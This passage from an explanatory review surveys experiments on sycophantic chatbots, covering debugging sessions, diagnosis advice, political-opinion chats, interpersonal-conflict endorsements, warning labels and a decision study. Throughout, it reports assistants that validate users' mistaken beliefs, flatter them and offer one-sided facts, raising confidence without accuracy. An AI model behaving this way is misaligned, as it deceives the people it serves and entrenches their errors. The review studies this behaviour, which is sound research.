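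Another analysis tracked beliefs as they moved between wrong, neutral and correct. The less sycophantic chatbot turned more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones (p = .005). The test treats its 576 ratings (24 students × 12 statements × 2 programs) as independent. But a student who becomes convinced that the data are the problem will probably change several ratings at once, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

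The total number of correct beliefs after the session did not differ significantly between the chatbots, but how confidently students held them did. In the researchers' statistical model, the sycophantic chatbot lowered the confidence-weighted score by about 22 points among students who used AI chatbots less often, compared with an estimated 4 points or so among frequent users. This could mean that experience protects people, but the study had only 24 students, so each of these groups was very small.

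The comparison chatbot corrected students more than an ordinary assistant would. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and with each message they received a list of the student's likely misconceptions from another model that had access to the solutions. GPT-4.1 tended to correct whatever was on the list without being told to. The researchers had to tell the sycophantic version to affirm the student's beliefs and never contradict them. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference between the two chatbots.

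The researchers also encouraged the students to begin with their own hypotheses. In pilot sessions, people who asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, revealed little about their beliefs, and the two chatbots behaved alike. An assistant can't easily endorse a mistake the user never mentions. In ordinary use, the effect therefore depends partly on how people phrase their questions.

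With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that a fully repaired program would have brought, compared with about 5% with the sycophantic one, which the researchers could not distinguish from no improvement. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a misconception, got code unrelated to the real problem and spent several exchanges trying to make it run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

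This happened even though students could run the program and see how well the model performed. A disappointing score shows that something is still wrong, but not which belief is at fault. It could also mean that the code implemented a correct idea badly, which is how this student seems to have interpreted it.

Correction didn't always work either. Another student told the less sycophantic chatbot that a model with only six inputs could not be overfitting, and the chatbot explained that it could. The student ignored the advice, kept the belief and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of the correction.

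Most students did not notice what the sycophantic chatbot was doing. In interviews, seven of the 24 described a difference related to agreement, such as one chatbot merely validating their ideas. Five noticed only something else, such as the tone or the formatting, and 12 noticed nothing. Some attributed the difference to themselves, including one student who thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because of their own uninformed questions. Several knew from their own use that chatbots agree too readily, but most of them evidently still did not spot it here.

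On average, the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. Their ratings of whether each chatbot had made them more confident in their ideas also did not differ significantly, which is further reason to doubt that the sycophantic one strengthened their beliefs. They did report that the less sycophantic one gave them more alternative ideas and that they improved the program more with it. So they had some sense that this session had gone better, but they did not connect the difference to how much the other chatbot had agreed with them.

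### A second opinion on a diagnosis

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a single AI reply, whereas the endorsements in Bo and colleagues' study came mixed with code, explanations and failed attempts. The 81 participants read short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation, and chose and rated again. Each participant did this for eight cases. The AI backed the diagnosis they had just chosen in half of the cases and a different one in the other half.

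On average, confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by 0.09 after contradiction. On a 100-point scale, the rise would be about 16 points, which is more than the confirming assistant produced in the number game. Nearly all of the gap between agreement and disagreement came from increased confidence, whereas in the number game most of it came from decreased confidence.

The small loss of confidence after contradiction is misleading because participants switched to another diagnosis in 45.7% of those cases, compared with 1.2% of the cases where the AI agreed. Many of the second ratings after contradiction were therefore for a new diagnosis that the AI had just recommended. People who kept their first choice may have lost a lot of confidence while those who switched gained some, and the average would not show either change. The ratings after agreement don't have this problem,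 because almost everyone was still rating the same diagnosis.

Confidence might also have risen after agreement for other reasons. Each recommendation included two or three sentences linking the diagnosis to the symptoms, for example that the symptoms had begun right after a large meal. These sentences could tell participants something they hadn't thought of. Participants also had no obvious reason to think that the AI was tailoring its advice to them. If they took it for an independent second opinion, they were right to become more confident. But the AI agreed half the time whatever they chose, so its agreement carried no information. Every case included a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how much confidence would have risen if participants had just looked at the same case twice.

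The researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness. They wrote the cases from an artificial dataset of diseases and symptoms, and no doctor checked them. So the 0.96-point rise in confidence is an average over right and wrong diagnoses in unknown proportions. The data can't confirm that people gained confidence in the wrong diagnoses too, but it seems likely, since a layperson who picks a wrong diagnosis gets the same kind of plausible explanation as one who picks the right one.

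The study mainly aimed to compare a human-sounding voice with a machine-like one. Participants clearly heard the difference, but it had no significant effect on their diagnoses or confidence. The researchers recruited mostly from their own extended networks, and 16 participants took part at an event in return for a slice of pizza.

Agreement from an AI can reinforce experts' mistakes too. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated what percentage of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect that Rosbach and colleagues call false confirmation. Time pressure weakened the effect, though it should have strengthened it if people accepted agreement merely because they were in a hurry.

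An experiment with known answers could fill the gap in the diagnosis study, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that a trial group got only 47% right while reporting 64% confidence on average. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each and answered again. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

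An assistant that always argues for the wrong answer will contradict people who are right and endorse the mistakes of people who are wrong. Jones and colleagues mainly report how often such an assistant persuaded people, not how much more confident it made those who already agreed, but their results bear on whether people can learn to discount a bad source. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time. Flattery was the tactic that most often accompanied successful persuasion.

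People did not notice on their own that an assistant was wrong, even after five conversations in which it was wrong every time. It is therefore doubtful that users could work out how often an assistant agrees with wrong answers, which they would need to know to weigh its agreement correctly. Someone asking about symptoms or a faulty program often gets no timely feedback, or feedback that is hard to interpret.

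### When the assistant supplies the error

Confidence rises much more in experiments in which people adopt an error from the assistant. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people, over five experiments, six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it almost always got these questions wrong.

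Across several experiments in which people were not paid for accuracy, those without access to the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with access answered 9.2% correctly. Only one of these experiments asked about confidence. In that experiment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it, while accuracy was 28% without it and 10% with it. Access to the AI also nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, which fell from 44% to 3% of answers in one experiment.

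People consulted the AI less often when they gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. In the experiment that measured confidence, their accuracy with the AI rose from 10% to 17%, but their confidence stayed about the same, at 73.5.

The 46-point difference in confidence is almost five times the gain from confirming examples in the number game. But it doesn't measure the effect of endorsement, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask people for an answer before they could consult the AI. People with the AI were usually rating their confidence in the answer it gave them, while people without it were rating their confidence in their own guess.

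People who declined to answer also rated their confidence, presumably as low, and nearly all of them were in the group without the AI. Their ratings explain only a small part of the difference between the groups. Even if they had all reported zero confidence, the rest of that group would have averaged about 36.

Some participants seem to have deferred to the AI instead of becoming surer of their own answers. People with access to the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so Marcoccia and colleagues infer that some gave up an answer they knew or could have worked out. Those people would have done better with an assistant that agreed with them.

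One reason for the large difference is that people started with little confidence in their own answers. Another may be that people have less reason to suspect flattery when they haven't suggested the answer to the assistant. The rise is therefore evidence of how far people trust an assistant's knowledge, and that trust could also make endorsements persuasive. But its size can't be used to estimate the effect on people who state a mistaken belief and hear that they are right.

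Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether an AI's answers were accurate. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the participants accepted the AI's wrong answers 80% of the time.

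A friendly manner can make people more likely to accept such errors. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as forests and internet law. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. The chatbot was neutral with some participants, while with others it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered further help. All participants could search the web or ask another AI.

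When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm, with an estimated doubling of the odds, roughly (p = .030). But warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy on those same questions (p = .347), so the finding is fairly fragile. The option to check helped less than one might hope, because people varied widely in whether they used it. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none.

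Yazan and colleagues use "agreement" to mean that the participant chose the chatbot's answer, not that the chatbot agreed with the user, as in sycophancy. The warm chatbot praised people for asking a question, not for their answers, which they hadn't given yet. Participants rated their confidence only once, after answering, and the researchers used the rating to predict what people chose. More confident participants were somewhat less likely to have chosen the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. Confident people may have resisted the chatbot, or people may have become confident because they had checked elsewhere and found that it was wrong.

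The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading claims in search results, so it probably endorsed false beliefs that some of these participants already held. People who said they were familiar with a topic were also more likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answer, perhaps because it matched what they had heard before. To find out whether participants already believed the wrong answers, the researchers would have had to ask for an answer and a confidence rating before showing the chatbot's response.

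## Experiments on political opinions and personal conflicts

Questions about politics and personal conduct usually have no established correct answer. If a supporter of gun control becomes surer of her view after talking to an agreeable assistant, nobody can show that she is more mistaken than before. The assistant may have told her something true that justifies the extra confidence.

Researchers need an outside standard to show error, and disagreement between people can provide one. Suppose that 100 people argue about whether a new gun law would reduce deaths, with 50 on each side. Whatever the truth is, 50 of them are right, so their confidence in their own answers should average 50%. If it averages 70% and agreeable assistants raise it to 75%, the group has become more overconfident, even though nobody can tell which half is wrong. This method works only for questions of fact. Whether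 the law would be worth the burden on gun owners also depends on people's values, so two people can reasonably be sure of opposite answers. For personal conflicts, researchers can instead ask outsiders who was in the wrong.

### How much surer people become

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of that view. They then had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave both ratings again. There were four versions of the chatbot:

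- The sycophantic version had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view.
- The disagreeable version had instructions to question that view and open the participant up to others.
- The default version had no such instructions.
- The control version talked about owning cats and dogs.

The second experiment used the same four groups with 1,019 people, a newer model (GPT-5) and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

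*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and attitude extremity by 2.68. The disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control chat. If the first two figures are also differences from the control chat, agreement accounts for slightly more than half of the five-point gap in extremity between the two groups. In the number game, by contrast, most of the gap came from players who lost confidence. The paper's abstract reports that the disagreeable chatbots also lowered certainty but doesn't give an amount, so agreement may account for a different share of the gap in certainty.

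The four-point rise is modest, less than half of what the confirming assistant produced in the number game. People probably have firmer views about abortion than about a rule they just guessed, and they have heard most of the arguments before.

Some of the four points could come from simply discussing the topic, since the control group talked about pets. The default chatbot also discussed gun control and did not significantly increase extremity, so a few minutes of discussion does not seem to be enough to make people's views more extreme. It might still make people more certain of them.

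In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar rise in confidence. They had 200 people discuss three proposals with GPT-5.4-mini: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. Each discussion lasted up to seven turns. Before and after each one, participants rated their opinion and, on a five-point scale, their confidence.

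Each participant talked to one of four versions of the model. The objective version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement and to disagree respectfully where appropriate. The default version had no such instructions. The mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons why the user might be right but could gently raise concerns, and the strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

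Confidence rose by 0.382 points on average, or about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The rise did not differ significantly between the versions (p = .298). Even people who talked to the objective version generally became more confident, so much of the rise probably came from something other than sycophancy. Participants may have gained confidence by putting their reasons into words, as in Heath and Gonzalez's experiments, or by learning more about the topic. Every participant discussed every proposal, so the study can't separate these causes.

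This result doesn't contradict the one from Rathje and colleagues. Their four-point rise in certainty would be about 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Naveed and Fain could easily have missed an effect that small, because they had about 50 people for each version of the assistant, compared with roughly 270 per group in the gun-control experiment.

They did find a difference in how often confidence fell:

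| Version of the assistant | Accepted users' assumptions in a separate test | Discussions in which the opinion moved away from neutral | Discussions in which confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 50% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The odds of a fall were about five times as high with the objective version as with the default one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14. There was a fall in roughly 20 discussions with the objective version and five with the default one. This difference was significant by itself (p = .0065), but the overall test of whether the four versions differed was not quite significant after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they examined (p = .056).

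Confidence fell more often with the objective version, although the average rise did not measurably differ. Falls were rare in all conditions, so they had little effect on the average. Ten extra one-point falls per hundred discussions would reduce the average rise by only 0.1 points, which is hard to detect with so few people.

Agreement alone also doesn't easily explain the pattern in the last column. If people lose confidence when an assistant fails to agree with them, the strongly sycophantic version should have produced the fewest drops in confidence, but it produced more than the default version. That difference may be chance, or an assistant that agreed with everything may have made some people suspicious.

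The objective version seemed to limit how extreme people's opinions became. Opinions moved away from neutral in 19% of discussions with it and in 26 to 28% of discussions with the other three versions. However, Naveed and Fain present these percentages only descriptively, and opinions changed in any direction about equally often with all four versions.

Neither study had correct answers to check people's views against, so calling their extra certainty overconfidence, as Rathje and colleagues do in their title, needs further argument. Rathje and colleagues recruited fairly balanced numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so certainty rose in a group whose members hold opposing views and can't all be right. People's ratings of their own intelligence and empathy also rose, which points to overconfidence too. A group of ordinary people should rate themselves as about average overall, so a rise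 above that is an error even though nobody knows whose ratings are wrong.

### Feeling in the right

Opinions about one's own conduct seem easier to shift. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people and registered their analysis plans in advance. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and the community votes on whether they were in the wrong. In all four conflicts, the community had voted against the poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants did not know about the vote. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's conduct.

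In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, similar to one of four examples, and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. One version of the assistant endorsed their conduct and the other disapproved of it. Afterwards, participants in all three experiments rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

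| Experiment | People | Difference in feeling "in the right" | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written conflicts, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Written conflicts, with replies labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chats about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

All the differences are between people who received an endorsement and people who received criticism. The effect also appeared in the letters people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsement.

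The average ratings given here are rough estimates based on the percentages. In the first experiment, people rated themselves at about 3.3 after criticism and 5.3 after an endorsement. The midpoint was 4, so the typical person who received criticism thought she was in the wrong, and the typical person who received an endorsement thought she was in the right. The groups therefore differed in their verdicts, not just in their confidence. In the live chats, the averages were about 4.2 and 5.2.

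The averages after an endorsement were similar in all three experiments, between 5.1 and 5.3. The effect was smaller in the live chats because people there thought better of their own conduct after criticism than people in the other experiments did. Perhaps people defend something they really did more firmly than something they only imagined doing.

Participants didn't rate their conduct before the conversation, and all of them got either an endorsement or criticism, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from the endorsement. If people with a real conflict would have rated themselves at 5 without talking to an assistant, the endorsement added only 0.2 points and the criticism took away 0.8. If they would have rated themselves at 4.2, the whole difference came from the endorsement.

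Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They explain that people often interpreted replies meant to be neutral as implicit approval, which suggests that an assistant can encourage a user by not objecting. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a later study on how such assistants affect people's relationships, included a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without taking a side, on the grounds that affirming and challenging a user may each have separate effects. But if users interpret neutrality as approval, a group that has no conversation would give a cleaner comparison.

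The sycophantic assistant in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did at the time. The one-point difference is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of choosing one of those systems over a more critical one, though it doesn't measure whether people would be better off asking nobody.

Whether the endorsements made people more mistaken depends on the experiment. In the written conflicts, endorsements moved people away from the community's verdict, which serves as an outside standard. That standard is imperfect because the voters had read only one side's account and may share the norms of a particular website. When Cheng and colleagues used the judgments of paid online workers instead, they got similar results on how often models side with people in the wrong.

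The live chats have no such standard. Some of the 800 participants had presumably behaved well, and the disapproving assistant misled them. It would help to have both parties to a conflict consult the assistant, because it can't be correct in telling each of them that they were in the right unless neither was to blame. Naveed and Fain did this without human participants, giving models 1,591 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The default version cleared both people in 25% of the pairs, and the strongly sycophantic version cleared both in 63%. An experiment that recruited both parties to real conflicts could test whether each of them believed the assistant's verdict.

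### One-sided facts and flattery

A typical agreeable reply tells users that they are right, praises them and gives them supporting facts. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the facts from the validation and praise. The 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Some sycophantic chatbots offered facts in favour of the participant's view, and others only validated it. Likewise, some disagreeable chatbots offered facts and others did not.

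People's attitudes were more extreme after talking with chatbots that agreed with them than with chatbots that disagreed, but only when the chatbots offered facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts explain the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation affects how much people enjoy the conversation. If so, removing an assistant's compliments but leaving its selective facts would make it less pleasant to use without reducing its effect on how extreme or certain users become.

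This result fits the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot misled its users just by choosing which true facts to mention. It is also evidence against self-esteem as the main cause, because if it were, validation without facts should also have made people more extreme. But the reported comparison is between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots, so it doesn't show which of them caused the difference. Facts against people's views may have moderated their attitudes, while facts in favour changed little because people already knew them. Comparing each kind of chatbot with the control chat would show which one changed attitudes.

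Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they also seem to have mistaken the one-sided selection of facts for a fair sample.

Omission may matter in personal conflicts as well. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective, although they describe this result as exploratory. If a user has spent a week thinking about her own grievances, an assistant may make her feel justified without offering any new facts, just by never asking how her friend saw things. Participants felt no more in the right after a warm, human-sounding endorsement than after a machine-like one.

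Participants in these experiments often described the sycophantic assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the source label, endorsements had a stronger effect on people who considered the reply objective. This is consistent with people gaining confidence because they mistake a source's agreement for good judgment. However, the researchers did not control how objective people found the reply, and people who already felt they were in the right might have found it objective because it agreed with them.

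Flattery might even make agreement less convincing. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) describes an experiment that varied flattery and agreement separately. 224 Americans talked about self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. Every chatbot began with a neutral overview of the benefits and risks, then asked for the participant's opinion. After that, adaptive chatbots gave only arguments on the participant's side, while consistent ones kept presenting both sides. Half of the chatbots of each type also praised the participant, and the others kept a neutral tone.

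When the chatbot offered praise, people found it less authentic if it adapted to their opinion than if it stayed balanced (3.55 vs. 4.03 on a seven-point scale). Without praise, they found the adaptive chatbot more authentic (4.09 vs. 3.71). Among those who got both agreement and praise, 26 wrote sceptical comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". But a participant whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone doubted that it did so because of its programming, and wrote, "I think I was making good points."

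The chatbot had instructions to move to whichever side the user chose. When it moved from a balanced overview to his side, he took this as a sign that his arguments were good.

Sun and Wang did not measure confidence, and people's attitudes did not change significantly overall. They did count how many people with a positive or negative opinion kept it or moved further in the same direction, which they call reinforcement:

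| Chatbot | Neutral tone | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| Consistent | 57.1% | 60.4% |

This suggests that neutral agreement entrenches opinions most, but the evidence is weak. People whose opinions did not change were counted as reinforced, so the percentages partly reflect that balanced chatbots changed more minds. With about 50 people in each group, the highest and lowest figures differ by roughly eight people, and Sun and Wang report no statistical test of that difference. Participants also barely noticed the praise. They rated the praising chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of heavy flattery.

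### Warning labels

If people gain confidence because they mistake an agreeable assistant for a discerning one, telling them that it tends to agree with users should reduce the effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people. As in the earlier live chats, participants discussed a real conflict for eight turns, but this time everyone got the sycophantic assistant, which was instructed to treat their conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

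The four groups differed only in the banner above the chat. The first group saw no banner, and the second saw a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human. The third read a warning that the chatbot might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong. The fourth read the same warning plus a statement that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Simply telling people that the chatbot was AI, which recent legislative proposals focus on, had no detectable effect on any measure. Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the assistant less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. People who saw these warnings also rated themselves as slightly less in the right, by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, but this difference was not statistically significant. Their willingness to repair the relationship hardly changed.

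The results don't rule out that warnings slightly reduce the assistant's influence, although Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings only change how people see it. The drop in how objective the assistant seemed (0.11) was barely larger than the drop in how strongly people felt they were in the right, even though only the first was significant. The researchers had also decided in advance to conclude that a warning had no meaningful benefit only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For feeling in the right, the confidence intervals for the two sycophancy warnings extend past that threshold, to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20.

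Any benefit from a warning is probably modest. Cheng and colleagues found a difference of about one point in their live chats, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging by its confidence interval. Even the most optimistic estimate of a warning's effect would remove only about a third of that difference.

The warnings also did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through these feelings instead of through people's considered opinion of the assistant. They also suggest that users may accept that the assistant misleads people in general but doubt that it is misleading them. They cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic assistants caused in political discussions.

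The wording of the warnings may be part of the problem, because users can't tell from "may agree" how often the assistant endorses people who are wrong. In the earlier example, agreement from an assistant that endorses 70% of such people should raise a user's confidence from 60% to 67%. A user who believes the warning and allows for it, but assumes the figure is only 20%, will end up far too confident, at 88%.

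## Does an ordinary assistant entrench people more than no assistant?

An ordinary assistant seems to entrench people less than no assistant on average, at least for the decisions that Conlon and Schwardmann tested. In their study, a working paper in the CESifo economics series, 1,510 Americans made ten decisions each, some after talking to a chatbot and some without. People ended up further from their first inclination after chatting with a default assistant than without a chat, even though the assistant mostly argued for that inclination.

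### Ten decisions, with and without a chat

All 30 decisions came from an earlier study by Enke and colleagues, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited a particular result. Seven have a correct answer, such as the total tax on an income of $50,000. The other 23 include how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser, how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, and how much to pay for two bags of coffee. Real money could depend on the choice in 24 of the 30.

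Each decision had five steps:

1. The participant read a description and answered two questions to show that she understood it.
2. She clicked one of two buttons to say which way she was leaning, for instance toward sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".
3. For about a third of her decisions she then went straight to the next step. For the rest she first chatted for two and a half to four minutes with either a default assistant or a more sycophantic one.
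4. She made her final decision.
5. She rated how certain she was and guessed what other people had chosen.

Both assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, assigned at random, and were instructed to be friendly and keep replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic one had a single extra instruction, to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each chat opened with a prewritten message stating the participant's leaning. Participants could edit this message but didn't in 86% of chats, so the assistant nearly always had the information it needed to agree with them.

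### How far the assistant took the user's side

The researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the options and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which ones came up in each of about 10,000 conversations. Four research assistants checked 160 of the conversations. They agreed with the model's judgments 79% of the time and with each other's 73% of the time.

The default assistant appears to have been about 14 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning, about half the 29 points that Conlon and Schwardmann report. The coefficients in their regression imply that it raised about 40% of the arguments on the user's side and 26% of those on the other side. The reported figure is the sum of two such gaps, one for each direction a user could lean. For the more sycophantic assistant, the shares are about 45% and 15%.

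The default assistant was still clearly sycophantic. In the average conversation, 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic assistant. In all 30 tasks, it was more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical. But over a third of its arguments went against the user's leaning.

One published conversation illustrates how an agreeable assistant can entrench people. Three people could each put up to $3 into a shared fund, which the researchers would multiply by 1.2 and split equally. A participant was leaning toward putting in little. The default assistant called this tempting, but pointed out that everyone would end up with less if they all thought that way, and suggested contributing 40 to 50%. It also calculated that the participant would get back only 40 cents for each dollar they contributed. The participant put in $1.61.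 Another participant with the same leaning put in nothing after the more sycophantic assistant praised their instincts and caution.

### Choices moved away from the first leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann use "polarization" for the gap between the average choices of people who leaned opposite ways, so an assistant polarizes choices if it widens this gap compared with no chat.

Without a chat, the gap between the two sides averaged 1.03 standard deviations. With the default assistant it shrank by 0.22, to 0.81, because each side moved about 0.11 toward the other. With the more sycophantic assistant it was about 1.00, which was not significantly different from no chat (p = 0.34). The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a narrowing of about 0.10 to a widening of about 0.04, so the sycophantic assistant probably did not polarize choices much on average. But it clearly lacked the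 default assistant's moderating effect, so sycophancy did affect participants.

The 0.22 figure may be somewhat inflated. Three of the decisions were yes-or-no, and if nearly everyone who leans toward cooperating goes on to cooperate, anything that makes people switch, even at random, will narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced those three choices with ratings of how certain people were, the overall effect fell to 0.14, which is still clearly different from zero.

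The default assistant narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only the coffee task gave any statistical support for a wider gap (p = .054), and with 30 tasks one would expect one or two such results by chance.

The most likely reason is still that the opposing arguments were newer to people than the supporting ones. More flattery moved people closer to their leaning, so they were probably not reacting against obvious flattery. The effect was also no larger in tasks where people took longer to decide, so extra thinking time does not explain it well. Across conversations, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the assistant's agreeableness or flattery did.

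### Confidence in the first leaning

Whether people became more confident depends on what they were confident about. The study's main confidence result concerns people's certainty that they had made a good final decision. After a chat with the default assistant, this certainty was 0.14 SD higher in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 SD higher in the other tasks. Errors were also 0.12 SD smaller in the tasks with a correct answer.

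Higher confidence alongside better answers is not evidence of entrenchment, but it doesn't show that the extra confidence was fully justified. The similar figures don't mean that confidence rose only as much as accuracy, because one is measured in standard deviations of error and the other in standard deviations of certainty. Some of the rise may also have come from writing about the decision rather than from the assistant's advice. The people with no chat didn't have to write anything about their decision, and Heath and Gonzalez found that explaining a choice can itself make people surer of it.

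An appendix reports the more relevant measure, confidence in the initial leaning. If a participant first leans toward sending a substantial amount but ends up 80% certain that the right amount is below $1.50, she counts as 20% certain of her leaning. The researchers then compared the two groups as they had for choices, so a wider gap means that people on the two sides had become surer of their opposing leanings.

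| | No chat | Default assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in choices (SD) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gap in confidence in the first leaning (SD) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The default assistant narrowed the gap in confidence by 0.07 SD, which is barely significant. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the estimate fell to 0.05 SD and was no longer significant (p = .18). So there is no sign that an ordinary assistant made people surer of their first inclination, and it may have made them slightly less sure.

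The more sycophantic assistant entrenched confidence relative to no chat, widening the gap by 0.12 SD, which was significant with or without the adjustment. The effect was small, with each side becoming about 0.06 SD surer of its leaning, or roughly two points out of 100 if the ratings had a standard deviation of 30. The assistant had no detectable effect on choices.

There is also a weaker hint that this extra confidence was unearned. In tasks with a correct answer, the more sycophantic assistant raised certainty about the final decision by 0.17 SD, at least as much as the default assistant did. But it reduced errors by only 0.10 SD, or 0.04 SD after the same adjustment, which is no clear improvement. The two assistants did not differ significantly in accuracy, though, so this pattern could be due to chance.

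If the effects change linearly between the two assistants, users' confidence in their first leaning starts to rise when about 68% of the assistant's arguments support them, and their choices start to polarize only at about 80%. By this estimate, the default assistant, at 62%, was much closer to entrenching people's confidence than to polarizing their choices, but the estimate rests on only two data points.

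### People who leaned the wrong way

Conlon and Schwardmann do not separately analyse participants whose initial leaning was wrong. This is the main gap in their evidence about false beliefs, because an assistant that made people surer of correct leanings would be helping them.

Their data could partly fill this gap. One task involves a Red Bag, in which 60% of the marbles are red, and a Blue Bag, in which 40% are red. The researchers pick one of the bags, with the Blue Bag twice as likely as the Red, and draw a red marble from it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it came from the Red Bag is 43%, so anyone leaning toward "Probably the Red Bag" is mistaken. One could compare how sure these people were of the Red Bag with and without a chat. The average across everyone can't settle this, because it might have stayed flat as a result of mistaken people gaining confidence while people who had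 leaned correctly lost some.

The indirect evidence is fairly encouraging. In the tasks with a correct answer, the default assistant moved choices 0.18 SD away from participants' initial leanings and made them more accurate, which would be unlikely if it routinely reinforced people's mistakes. Participants who had failed a comprehension question, and were presumably mistaken more often, moved about twice as far from their leanings as the others (0.36 vs. 0.19 SD, a nonsignificant difference). But both results concern choices, and results for the more sycophantic assistant show that choices and confidence can respond differently.

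### How far the result extends

The conversations lasted three minutes on average, with the assistant writing about 160 words. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that the effect wore off as participants worked through their ten tasks, but each task covered a new subject. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when someone repeatedly discusses the same belief with an assistant.

Most of the decisions were also unfamiliar, and participants had formed their leanings moments earlier. An opposing argument is probably more useful to someone who has just encountered a problem than to someone who has argued about it for years. The researchers reply that the tasks vary widely and that other experts did not consider them safe from sycophancy. They described the tasks to 249 other researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would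 affect people's choices. Of these, 82.3% predicted polarization, and only 10% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the one in the experiment.

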